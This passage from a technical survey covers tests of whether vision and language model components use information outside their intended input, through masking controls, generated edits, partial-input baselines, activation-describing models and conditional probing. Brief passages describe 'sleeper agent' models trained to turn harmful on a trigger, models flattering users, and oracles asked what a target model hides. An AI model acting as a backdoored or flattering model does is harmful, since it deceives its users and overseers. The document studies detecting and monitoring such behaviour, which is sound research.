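*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses more closely matched controls. The control regions come from the same image as the target, don't overlap it and are close to it in size. Some are shifted copies of the target's outline. The researchers also use these comparisons in training, rewarding a detector if removing the target region lowers its score and removing a control region doesn't change it.

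This seems to work better than the remedies that Raman and colleagues tried, although it needs annotated regions for some training images. Across six datasets, removing the target lowered the score by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 to 0.84 when training omitted the comparison term. Removing a control region lowered the score by at most 0.21 with or without that term. These are averages, so rises and falls on individual images may partly cancel.

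Other studies draw a heat map over the image to show where a detector's evidence appears to lie. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports that detectors trained without human concept labels often attend to unrelated regions, and *CBM-Bench* (2026) found poor localisation in detectors with very high concept accuracy. Such maps are weaker evidence than masking because, as Yan and colleagues point out, the features at one location may encode information from elsewhere in the image. A map can therefore peak on the tail while the score depends on the head.

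### When the mask itself changes the answer

Control masks reduce the off-distribution problem but do not remove it. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they black out irrelevant regions and leave the tumour visible, the label changes to "healthy". The classifier may have treated the black patches as a sign of health, so the change does not by itself show that it had found evidence of the tumour in healthy tissue.

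Sridhar and colleagues measure this distortion by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class with and without masks. If p(c) is the share of unmasked images that it assigns to class *c*, and q(c) is the share of masked ones, then

missingness bias = Σ_c q(c) log (q(c)/p(c)).

The result is zero when the shares are equal. If a classifier labelled half of the unmasked scans "healthy" and 90% of the masked ones, the bias would be 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.53 bits. A high value is a reason to distrust the masks, but it doesn't prove that they are at fault, because the predictions of a classifier that used the hidden regions could shift in the same way.

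Some of the available fixes suit this test better than others. Filling the gap with realistic content leaves the component unchanged, although the filling can introduce artefacts. Retraining the network on masked images makes it familiar with masks, but also changes the component under test. Sridhar and colleagues prefer to leave the network unchanged and fit a small linear correction to its outputs, so that predictions on masked images match those on the originals. This takes little computation and is useful for explaining predictions. It is risky for testing outside use, because real use of outside information also makes the two predictions differ, and the correction may remove part of the effect the tester wants to measure.

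The objection applies with more force to worst-case changes, which ordinary photographs may never resemble.

### Realistic pairs and generated edits

The best way to answer the objection is to compare the model's outputs on two realistic inputs that differ only in the outside information. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, so researchers generate them. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* uses an image-editing model to change one property of a photograph in small steps. In one experiment, the researchers trained three classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs. They trained one on dark cats and light dogs, another on light cats and dark dogs, and the third on cats and dogs of all colours. They therefore knew in advance which classifiers had been trained on data where fur colour predicted the species.

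When the fur of light cats was darkened step by step, the average size of the change in the output was 0.0010 for the classifier trained on all colours, 0.0025 for the one trained on dark cats and 0.0041 for the one trained on dark dogs. To check that a response is systematic, the experimenters shuffle the order of the outputs many times and recompute the statistic each time. If the output is unrelated to fur colour, the statistic for the real order should be similar to those for the shuffled orders.

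The editing model sometimes failed, particularly with backgrounds. In ten images whose edits the researchers had checked by hand, the measured effects were generally larger than the average over all images. Failed edits can therefore make a component look less dependent on outside information than it is.

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) run the converse test, changing the designated part while keeping the rest of the bird recognisably the same. They generated 38,400 images of birds with one substituted attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend not to produce such combinations, so they generate two images together, one of the jay and one of a bird with the wanted attribute, and average the two generation processes wherever they nearly agree. Software and human reviewers then discard faulty results.

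A concept model shown the altered jay still predicted a blue crown, along with every other attribute of an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues found the same weakness in a range of models, and *CBM-Bench* later reported that the models it tested could not identify the substituted attributes either. These models do well on ordinary photographs, so if their predictions don't change with the crown, much of their accuracy must come from elsewhere in the image, though the test doesn't show where.

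### From correlation to use in text: UNMASK

In text, the designated input is often the meaning and the outside information is a surface pattern, so the restriction is on which content the model uses, not which input channels it receives. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studies models that read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the MNLI training data, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contains a negation word. A model could use this pattern without comparing the sentences, but the odds ratio alone doesn't show that it does.

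UNMASK first shows unlabelled examples to a language model, which proposes patterns and writes each as a short program that returns true or false. This produced 625 candidates, which automatic repair and merging duplicates reduced to 172. UNMASK then tests each pattern for an association with a label, requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and repeats the test on held-out data. It selected ten of the patterns that passed, including words shared between the sentences, negation and an unusually long hypothesis.

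UNMASK next screens for reliance on each pattern, using real examples in which the pattern is present but its associated label is wrong, such as a hypothesis with "never" that doesn't contradict the premise. A model that relies on negation should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often on these examples than on examples without negation. All ten patterns passed this screen for both models tested, BERT and RoBERTa. The evidence is still correlational, because sentences with negation may differ from other sentences in other ways.

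For the causal check, a language model makes a small edit that removes the pattern and preserves the correct label. The pattern's own program confirms the removal, and a different language model checks the label. UNMASK then computes

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text),

where *y* is the label associated with the pattern. It counts the pattern as used if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired *t*-test gives a *p*-value below 0.01.

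BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing the overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 points, and removing negation lowered "contradiction" by 8. Three patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both models were trained on the same data and all three patterns had passed the screen for both.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, failed the check on both models. It combines a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava read this as showing that the models don't use the pattern, but the evidence for this is weak. The average drop was 7.4 points, larger than for two of the patterns that BERT did use, and the check used only 27 pairs. They estimate that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

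Film reviews gave a clearer negative result. Words such as "superb" and "stupid" correlate strongly with the rating, yet none of the 13 patterns tested on two datasets passed the causal check, and the average shifts were below 1 point. Because the edits had to preserve the sentiment, this shows that the model barely depends on those particular words when the rest of the review conveys the same opinion, not that it ignores sentiment words.

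The edits are the method's main weakness. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the correct label, but only 45 of 50 did so in the sentence-pair task, on a strict count. In some of the failures, "never" had become "rarely". A model should then be less confident of a contradiction, but the test would count this correct response as use of the pattern. If such changes in meaning occurred in 10% of pairs and lowered the score by 50 points each time, the average would fall by 5 points, enough to pass the 3-point threshold. The 15-point effect of word overlap is large enough to withstand this objection, but the effects of 7 or 8 points are less secure. An edit also removes several patterns at once when they occur in the same text, so the drop may be larger than any one pattern's contribution.

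### When nobody can edit the inputs

A tester who has only a log can check the observational condition, which is that the output is independent of *Z* given *D*. Strong evidence against this null hypothesis suggests that the component uses *Z*, provided the log records *D* in full.

One family of tests works by resampling. In the *holdout randomization test*, the tester fits a model that predicts the component's output from *D* and *Z*, then measures its error on records kept aside. Next, the tester replaces each record's *Z* with a random draw from the values that *Z* takes when *D* has that record's value, and measures the error again. If the null hypothesis holds, the real values of *Z* are no more informative than the draws, so the real error should fall anywhere among the resampled ones. After *K* rounds,

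p = (1 + number of rounds with an error no larger than the real one) / (K + 1).

With 999 rounds and no resampled error as small as the real one, *p* is 0.001.

Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, object that these tests need the distribution of *Z* given *D*, which is hard to estimate for images and text. They train two models instead. One predicts from *D* and *Z*, and the other receives a constant in place of *Z*. The constant isn't off-distribution for the second model, because that model has never seen anything else. The researchers then compare the two models' losses on *m* held-out records:

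Λ = Σ_i Δ_i / (√m σ̂), with Δ_i = loss with Z − loss without Z + ρε_i.

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the Δ_i, and a strongly negative Λ means that *Z* improves the prediction. The last term adds random noise ε_i of size ρ to keep the spread of the loss differences from vanishing. If *Z* is irrelevant, the two models end up almost identical, and the loss differences and their spread both shrink towards zero. Without the noise, a tiny difference in how well the models were fitted could then look significant.

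Dai and colleagues designed their test to find which features matter for a real-world outcome, such as a disease. It can show that a lung region is informative about the disease, but a given classifier may still ignore that region. To test a component, the tester must replace the outcome with the component's output.

The test is more sensitive with cross-entropy, which penalises a model according to the probability it gave the right answer, than with a count of wrong answers. With cross-entropy, the null hypothesis of equal losses is equivalent to conditional independence. An error count can miss a dependence on *Z*. If *Z* moves the probability of "brown tail" between 0.6 and 0.9, the best guess is "brown" either way, so using *Z* doesn't reduce the number of errors.

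All these tests lose power when *D* and *Z* almost always agree. In the two-bit example, component B outputs *D* XOR *Z*. If *Z* differs from *D* in a fraction *e* of cases, a resampled *Z* differs from the real one with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% when *e* is 10% and 2% when *e* is 1%. When *Z* is a perfect copy of *D*, resampling changes nothing, so *p* is always 1 even though B uses *Z* every time. Training a second model without *Z* doesn't help either, because *D* then contains all the information in *Z*.

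Near-perfect correlation can also produce false alarms. Component A outputs *D* and ignores *Z*. Suppose *Z* is easier to learn from, so the tester's fitted model predicts A's output from *Z* alone and is wrong in 1% of cases. If the tester estimates that *Z* differs from *D* in 2% of cases when it actually differs in 1%, the resampled values will cause about 200 errors in 10,000 records, compared with 100 for the real values. The tester would then conclude with great confidence that A uses *Z*.

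A longer log reduces both problems, but slowly. If *D* and *Z* disagree once in a thousand cases, a log of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no disagreement.

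## Withholding the designated input, and knowledge stored in the weights

The tests in the previous section keep the designated input and change the rest. In a *partial-input baseline*, the tester instead withholds the designated input and measures how well a model still does the task. If the model does much better than guessing, it is using other information, such as a cue in the remaining input or a fact it memorised in training.

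### Language inference without the premise

The best-known early example comes from natural language inference, where a model predicts whether a premise entails a hypothesis. The hypothesis alone shouldn't determine the answer, so a model given only the hypothesis should do no better than always choosing the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that such models did significantly better than that on six of ten datasets, and suggests word choice and grammar as the cause. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports 69% accuracy for a hypothesis-only model on SNLI, a popular three-label dataset where random guessing would achieve about 33%.

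*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes how to build a hypothesis-only baseline. A language model turns the hypothesis into a vector *z*, and a final layer turns *z* into three label probabilities, softmax(Uz + c). Training adjusts the language model, *U* and *c* using hypotheses without their premises, so an input with no premise isn't off-distribution for this model.

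A strong baseline shows that the data contain a shortcut, but a model trained on both sentences may not use it. Component A in the two-bit example ignores *Z*, even though *Z* predicts its output well. Similarly, UNMASK found surface patterns that predicted the labels but had no clear effect on RoBERTa.

Low accuracy from a hypothesis-only baseline doesn't show that the data are free of shortcuts. Some shortcuts need both inputs, such as counting the words that the premise and hypothesis share. A hypothesis-only model cannot detect this overlap, but BERT relies on it.

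### Vision-language models without the image

Recent tests of models that answer questions about images usually skip the training step. The tester gives an existing model the question without the image, or with a plain grey one if the model requires an image. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models answered 49% to 60% of 960 questions correctly without the image, and 57% to 94% with it. The researchers then repeated their main analysis for each model on only the questions it had missed without the image. This is a sensible precaution, though it may also remove questions that a model answers from the image when it has one and from the wording when it doesn't.

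The format of a question can reveal its answer. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without images on a five-option task about volume, where guessing would give 20%. It apparently exploited the fixed layout of the options. On three other tasks, removing the images barely changed the scores. But on one of them, all the models scored zero with or without images, so the unchanged score reflects failure at the task rather than a shortcut.

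Lucky guesses can also inflate a baseline. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. If five models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of four-option questions and 97% of yes/no questions. The real models didn't always guess (GPT-5.5 gave an empty response to 79% of the questions when it had no image), and many questions were open-ended. Even so, the 2,190 questions include some answered by lucky guesses as well as some answered through real shortcuts.

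A low score without the image can also mislead, because a model that receives no image may fall back on a default answer. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. The researchers conclude that nobody could answer these questions from the text alone, but the low scores could reflect default answers instead. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), several models answered "no" to every one of 300 yes/no questions when the image was missing. They scored 50%, and would have even if the wording had revealed every answer. A baseline trained on the questions alone would test the data better, because training would reward it for finding such clues.

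### Models that put activations into words

Knowledge stored in a model's weights is a particular problem for *activation verbalisation*, in which a describing model reports in words what a target model's activations contain. Li and colleagues tested two methods. *Patchscopes* copies a single activation, from the last token of a text, into a prompt such as "The official currency of", which the describing model then continues. Patchscopes needs no training when the two models are identical. *Latent interpretation tuning* (LIT) first fine-tunes the describing model on questions and answers about activations, then copies in the activations of every token at one layer.

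The benchmark described earlier asks for facts such as a country's currency, and an answer counted as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens of the output. On Llama 3, LIT did no better than the text-only baseline, and both scored 0.64. Patchscopes averaged 0.38, even though the scoring favoured it. It inserted the activation at each of 32 layers in turn and was marked correct if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. When Li and colleagues ran the same code one job at a time, Patchscopes rose to 0.49, still below the baseline.

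LIT and the baseline have equal averages but differ in some categories. LIT did better at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76), while the baseline did better at naming the country a food comes from (0.58 against 0.45), although that category has only 36 examples. The 20-token limit also penalises the text-only model, which tends to give longer answers, so the baseline score may understate how well a model can do from the text alone.

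### Recovering the text from the activations

A describing model that receives only activations can answer from the text only if the activations preserve it. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama 3 to reproduce texts from their activations at layer 15. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures overlap with the original text on a scale from 0 to 100.

Reconstructions from the activations of all tokens scored 95 on a kind of text that was not in the model's training data. With a single activation, Llama 3 scored 6 and T5, a smaller model, scored 13. These poorer reconstructions often kept the structure of a sentence but changed the details. For example, one replaced Pizza Hut Park with the Emirates Stadium in a sentence about a team's move.

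The researchers then gave the reconstructed texts to an ordinary Llama 3, which received no activations. It again averaged 0.64 with texts recovered from all the activations. With texts that T5 recovered from one activation, it averaged about 0.3, a little below Patchscopes. Text inversion is therefore enough to reach LIT's score on this benchmark. As with the hypothesis-only baseline, this result shows that LIT could work this way but doesn't prove that it does.

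### PersonaQA

A better test requires facts stored in the target's weights but not in the describing model's. Li and colleagues created 72 fictional people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The researchers used other language models to write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, then fine-tuned the target on these texts. The target then received only "My name is" and a person's name, and the describing model had to give that person's attributes.

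This dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the first, each person's attributes suit their name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, both the names and the attributes are made up. The table shows the share of countries that each method named correctly with Llama 3.

| Facts the target learned | Example | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
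| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With plausible facts, LIT was correct twice as often as the text-only baseline, which suggests that it got some information about the person from the activations. But its accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.03 when the facts were shuffled, and to zero when they were invented.

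Results for Ministral show that a weak text-only baseline can mislead. With plausible facts, LIT named every country correctly and the baseline named only 3% of them. Most of the baseline's failures were refusals or chatty replies that exceeded the 20-token limit. With shuffled facts, LIT's accuracy was 1%. Without the shuffled version, a tester would probably have concluded that LIT was reading the target's knowledge.

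With shuffled facts, Patchscopes seemed to do better on two attributes, scoring 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. To check this, Li and colleagues asked a text-only model each question 32 times and gave credit for any correct answer, and it scored 0.19 on both. Most of the apparent success can therefore come from having 32 chances to guess from a short list of common answers.

### How the describing model's memory imitates influence

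In terms of the formal condition, the two models together form one component, and the text and question are its designated input *d*. The outside information *z* is the set of facts that the target learned in fine-tuning. Here users want *z* to influence the description, because they hope to learn what the target knows. Shuffling the facts changes *z* but not *d*, so a faithful description should change too.

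When the target had learned the shuffled facts, 94% of LIT's answers about countries still matched the original, plausible facts. LIT's high score with plausible facts was therefore largely *imitated influence*. The describing model already associated the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan, for example, and it used that association instead of what the target had learned.

One objection is that the target also starts with this association, because it comes from the same family of models. Its activations might still represent "Pakistan" after it has learned "France", and LIT might be decoding that accurately. The shuffled version cannot rule this out.

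In a reverse experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the describing model on invented facts that the target model had never seen. LIT still gave answers matching the invented facts in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes did so in 24% to 50%. Since each attribute had at most ten possible values, guessing could explain much of this accuracy. But the describing model must have supplied the invented names, because the target had never encountered them.

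The zero scores on invented facts are harder to interpret, because the target's activations may have held little information about those facts for the describing model to extract. The target had learned the facts and completed sentences about them with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute, but it may not retrieve someone's favourite food while processing "My name is". In a larger version of the dataset with at most ten values per attribute, a probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25.

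Li and colleagues used models with 8 billion parameters and mostly tested question answering. They also tried pairing models from different families, which should make it easier to tell which model's knowledge an answer reflects. But when they used Ministral to describe Llama 3's activations, LIT's accuracy on currencies fell from 0.79 to zero, so this comparison was of little use. They suggest looking for questions that the two models naturally answer differently, for example because their training data end at different dates.

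### Later tests of activation readers

*Activation Oracles* reports a rerun of the shuffled test with 100 people and a describing model, called an oracle, with more varied training. The oracle's accuracy was about 14% with open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained describing model. With Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, but results for the different training mixtures were within error of each other. This is some evidence that the oracles read the target's knowledge, since the names no longer suggest the answers. But training may also have improved the oracles' guesses. Running them on targets that never learned the facts would help separate the two explanations.

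In the experiment described earlier, the descriptions varied with the target model's secret word even though the text stayed the same. Fixed knowledge in the describing model's weights cannot explain this variation, but the model may still produce some words often, whatever the target's secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks for this by counting how often descriptions of one model mention another model's secret word. Such mentions were rare for most words, but "book" appeared in 40% of descriptions of models that had a different secret. Much of the apparent success with "book" may therefore come from the describing model's tendency to produce that word.

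Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested an oracle fine-tuned from the Chinese model Qwen3 with and without the activations. They asked it what the target model was hiding about three censored topics, including the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The oracle sometimes revealed more without the activations. Its weights retained Qwen3's knowledge of these topics, and its fine-tuning seems to have loosened the censorship. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version, recommends withholding the activations as a standard check.

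The same researchers also kept the words fixed and changed what came before them. They collected 54 neutral phrases that the target had written both when a problem was complete and when it was missing information. The oracle gave the same verdict in both cases for 53 of the phrases, and it never correctly identified the missing information.

A steering experiment gave better evidence that the oracle uses the target's activations, although it tested an artificial change. The researchers added a "pirate" direction to the activations, so weakly that the text barely changed. The oracle detected the shift, but a model that read only the text identified no difference.

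Some of the poor results on yes/no questions may reflect a default answer, as in the vision tests. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles made from Qwen models often answer "no" whatever the question. On a test of whether the target was flattering the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance. But its scores for "yes" and "no" still distinguished the cases fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83 (the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one). Default answers cannot explain all the poor results, since Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUC on a flattery test and found 0.60 at best.

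Natural language autoencoders, the description-and-reconstruction pairs introduced earlier, also add details from memory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example in which a text is about a historical dynasty and the description may falsely claim that it names a particular king. The description gets the theme right, but the describing model seems to fill in the rest. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting the target's behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

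The question can also supply the answer. When Li and colleagues asked about a New Zealand coin and asserted that the currency must be the shekel, LIT's answer agreed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a model that turns an activation into text without receiving any question. This prevents that kind of prompting, but the model can still add facts stored in its weights.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report the best results against a text-only baseline in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave Qwen3-8B either a text or descriptions of its own activations on that text, and asked it to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. Across 32 wordings of the prompt, the model was almost always more accurate with the descriptions, so a poor choice of prompt probably doesn't explain the difference.

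The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 inferred these attributes from the text much more accurately than Qwen3-8B did, so the text does contain clues to them. The descriptions therefore seem to reveal inferences that Qwen makes but doesn't report when asked. This advantage doesn't extend to every task. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several activation-reading methods, including these autoencoders, did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

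A model that is only prompted may still be too weak a baseline. In Bauer and colleagues' test, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 at explaining why a target was about to change its line of reasoning when it received the last 50 activations. It beat Qwen3-8B with the full text, but only the oracle had been trained for this kind of question. Early in the project, the researchers also trained a model on the same tasks with the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed similarly to the oracle, though they consider this result too uncertain to be strong evidence.

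The text-only model is a copy of the target, so it can compute much the same activations from the text. Even a reliable tie between it and the oracle would therefore not prove that the oracle ignores the activations. A tie would mean the oracle offers little advantage for monitoring a model whose text is available. The oracle could still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains, or for auditing a target whose knowledge differs from its own.

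## Reading outside information from activations with probes

A probe learns to predict one property from labelled activations, so a tester can use it to check whether a particular piece of outside information is present at a location in a network. Unlike models that describe activations, which can use facts stored in their own weights, a probe starts training with no such facts.

### Training and scoring a probe

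Suppose a tester wants to know whether a tail detector's activations carry the colour of the bird's head. The tester runs the detector on many photographs and records the activations *h* at one location, along with the colour of each head. The detector's weights stay fixed. The tester then fits a linear probe,

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b),

where *W* is a matrix of weights, *b* is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to give the recorded colours the highest possible probability. For a property with only two values, a single score w·h + b is enough, and *w* is then a direction in the space of activations. A nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers.

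The tester scores the probe on photographs left out of its training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that the score needs a baseline for comparison. If 88% of the birds have brown heads, a probe that always predicts "brown" will be right 88% of the time.

### Presence without use

A successful probe shows that the property is predictable from the activations, but the network may not use it. In the three-digit network of Geiger and colleagues, for instance, choosing a unit by probe accuracy would pick the wrong one. A probe reads the digit *k* perfectly from a unit that has no effect on the output, but much less accurately from the unit that holds the full sum, which does affect the output. If the digits are independent and uniformly random, the best estimate of *k* from the sum is a third of the sum, which explains only a third of the variance in *k*.

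Trained networks also carry information that their task doesn't require. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built training data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help the network with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the network's activations.

Low probe accuracy doesn't prove the information is absent, because the network may encode it in a form the probe cannot read. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes mainly to suggest hypotheses, which other methods then test.

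Sometimes a tester only needs to know whether information is present in the activations. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models trained to switch to harmful behaviour when a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector identified the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99, which is good enough for an alarm whether or not the model uses the direction that the detector reads.

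### Random labels and untrained networks

A powerful probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on a real task and a control task. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

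| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly any set of tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably make it more selective.

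Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task, has drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. It gives "love" a single random tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Activations that identify each word clearly make its random tag easier to learn, so the control score partly reflects the activations.

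A control works best when it preserves the shortcut that the tester is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. On average, their AUC was 0.26 higher than the control's with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 higher with Llama 3.1 8B.

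An auditor can adapt this control by shuffling the labels for the outside information *Z* among cases with the same designated input *D*. If a probe does just as well on the shuffled labels, its accuracy is not evidence that it reads anything about *Z* beyond what *D* reveals.

Another common control is to probe an untrained copy of the network. Random weights mix the inputs without erasing them, and Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from such networks. The comparison shows how much training adds to what a probe can recover, but it cannot rule out that a component uses outside information. If the head's pixels reach an activation through the network's connections, a probe may recover the head's colour equally well before and after training, even if the trained detector has come to depend on that colour.

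### Conditional probing

None of these standard controls asks whether the designated input already reveals the outside information. *Conditional probing*, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Conditional probing*, does so directly. The tester trains one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline plus the activations. To test for outside information, the baseline should be the designated input *d*. The result is

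gain = Perf([d; h]) − Perf([d; 0]),

where Perf is a probe's performance on held-out data, the brackets join two lists of numbers into one, and 0 is a constant that fills the place of the missing activations.

This differs from probing *h* and *d* separately and subtracting the scores. Suppose an activation records only whether the head's colour differs from the tail's. On its own, it may reveal little about the head's colour, so it would score worse than the tail's colour and the difference would be negative. But combined with the tail's colour, it can reveal the head's colour exactly. Conditional probing detects this information because the probe also receives *d*.

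In the two-bit example, *D* is a fair coin and *Z* matches it 90% of the time. Component A outputs *D*, and component B outputs *D* XOR *Z*. The table shows how accurately each probe predicts *Z*, given enough data.

| What the probe receives | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 90% | 50% |
| *D* only | 90% | 90% |
| *D* and output, linear probe | 90% | 90% |
| *D* and output, nonlinear probe | 90% | 100% |

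A's output is a copy of *D*, so the conditional probe finds no information about *Z* in it beyond what *D* provides. Given *D*, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about *Z* remain with or without the output. An ordinary probe still predicts *Z* from the output with 90% accuracy, which might suggest that A uses *Z*.

For component B, the nonlinear conditional probe removes all 0.47 bits, but the linear one removes none. When B outputs 1, *Z* is 1 if *D* is 0 and 0 if *D* is 1. A linear probe has only one weight for B's output, and the two cases are equally common, so the best weight is zero. A tester who used only linear probes would wrongly conclude that B uses no outside information.

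Hewitt and colleagues make this dependence on the type of probe explicit. They define the uncertainty that remains about *Z* after a probe receives *r* as

H_V(Z | r) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ f(Z | r),

where *V* is the set of probes allowed, such as all linear ones, and f(Z | r) is the probability that probe *f* gives to the true value. The gain in bits is then H_V(Z | d) − H_V(Z | d, h). If *V* includes every possible function, this is the ordinary conditional mutual information between *Z* and *h* given *d*.

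Computation can make information easier for a limited set of probes to use without adding any. An encrypted document contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can use only the original. A test for outside information can therefore give a false positive. Suppose the pattern on a tail reveals the species, and the species reveals the colour of the head. A linear probe on the tail's pixels may fail to predict the head's colour, while a network that receives only the tail may compute the species and make it easy to read. The conditional probe would then show a gain even though all the information came from the tail. To avoid this, the baseline probe must be able to extract whatever the network could compute from the designated input, and the record of that input must be complete.

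If the tester meets both requirements, a gain at the component's output is evidence that the component uses outside information. A gain at an internal location shows that the information reached that location, but later layers may not use it.

In the control-task experiments, probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at predicting parts of speech than probes on the second, but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the first layer simply made the word easier to identify. Hewitt and colleagues used the method to test this explanation. Subtracting a word-identity baseline gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditioning on word identity gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the information that seemed to be lost between the layers was therefore already supplied by the word itself.

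### Text-only baselines and misleading queries

When the designated input is a text, the natural baseline is a classifier that reads only the text. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses such baselines to test probes that predict whether a user's request to an AI agent needs information from an external source, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer.

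The researchers trained the probes and three text-only classifiers on the same 1,600 queries. One classifier used counts of words and word pairs, another added short strings of characters, and the third used a general-purpose sentence encoder called E5. On 920 ordinary test queries, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three answers right 94.0% of the time. The text-only classifiers did so 83% to 86% of the time, so the wording alone was enough for most of the probes' success.

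The harder test used 220 queries whose wording suggests the wrong answer to one of the three questions. For example, one query describes a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need for live data, but the answer is in the query. On the question each query was misleading about, the probes were right 79.1% of the time and the baselines about 62%. When that question was whether processing was needed, the two word-based baselines scored 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the misleading wording seems to have caused errors.

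This result shows that the probes don't rely only on cues these three baselines can detect. They could still rely on subtler cues, such as the style of GPT-5, which wrote the misleading queries. Wording also affected the probes, whose accuracy on all three answers together fell from 94.0% to 60.5%.

The result also does not show that the activations contain information about the query from outside the text. Llama computes the activations from the text using its weights, and this computation can make the query's meaning easier for a linear probe to read. A text classifier as capable as Llama might perform as well as the probe.

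Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information to choose tools. They asked Llama to classify the queries itself, with four worked examples in the prompt, and it got all three answers right 68.0% of the time. In 29.6% of cases the probes were fully right and Llama was not, while the reverse happened in 3.6%. So some of the information that a probe can read may not influence what the model writes. But the probes learned the categories from 1,600 examples and the prompt contained only four, which could explain part of the gap.

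### Information split across several locations

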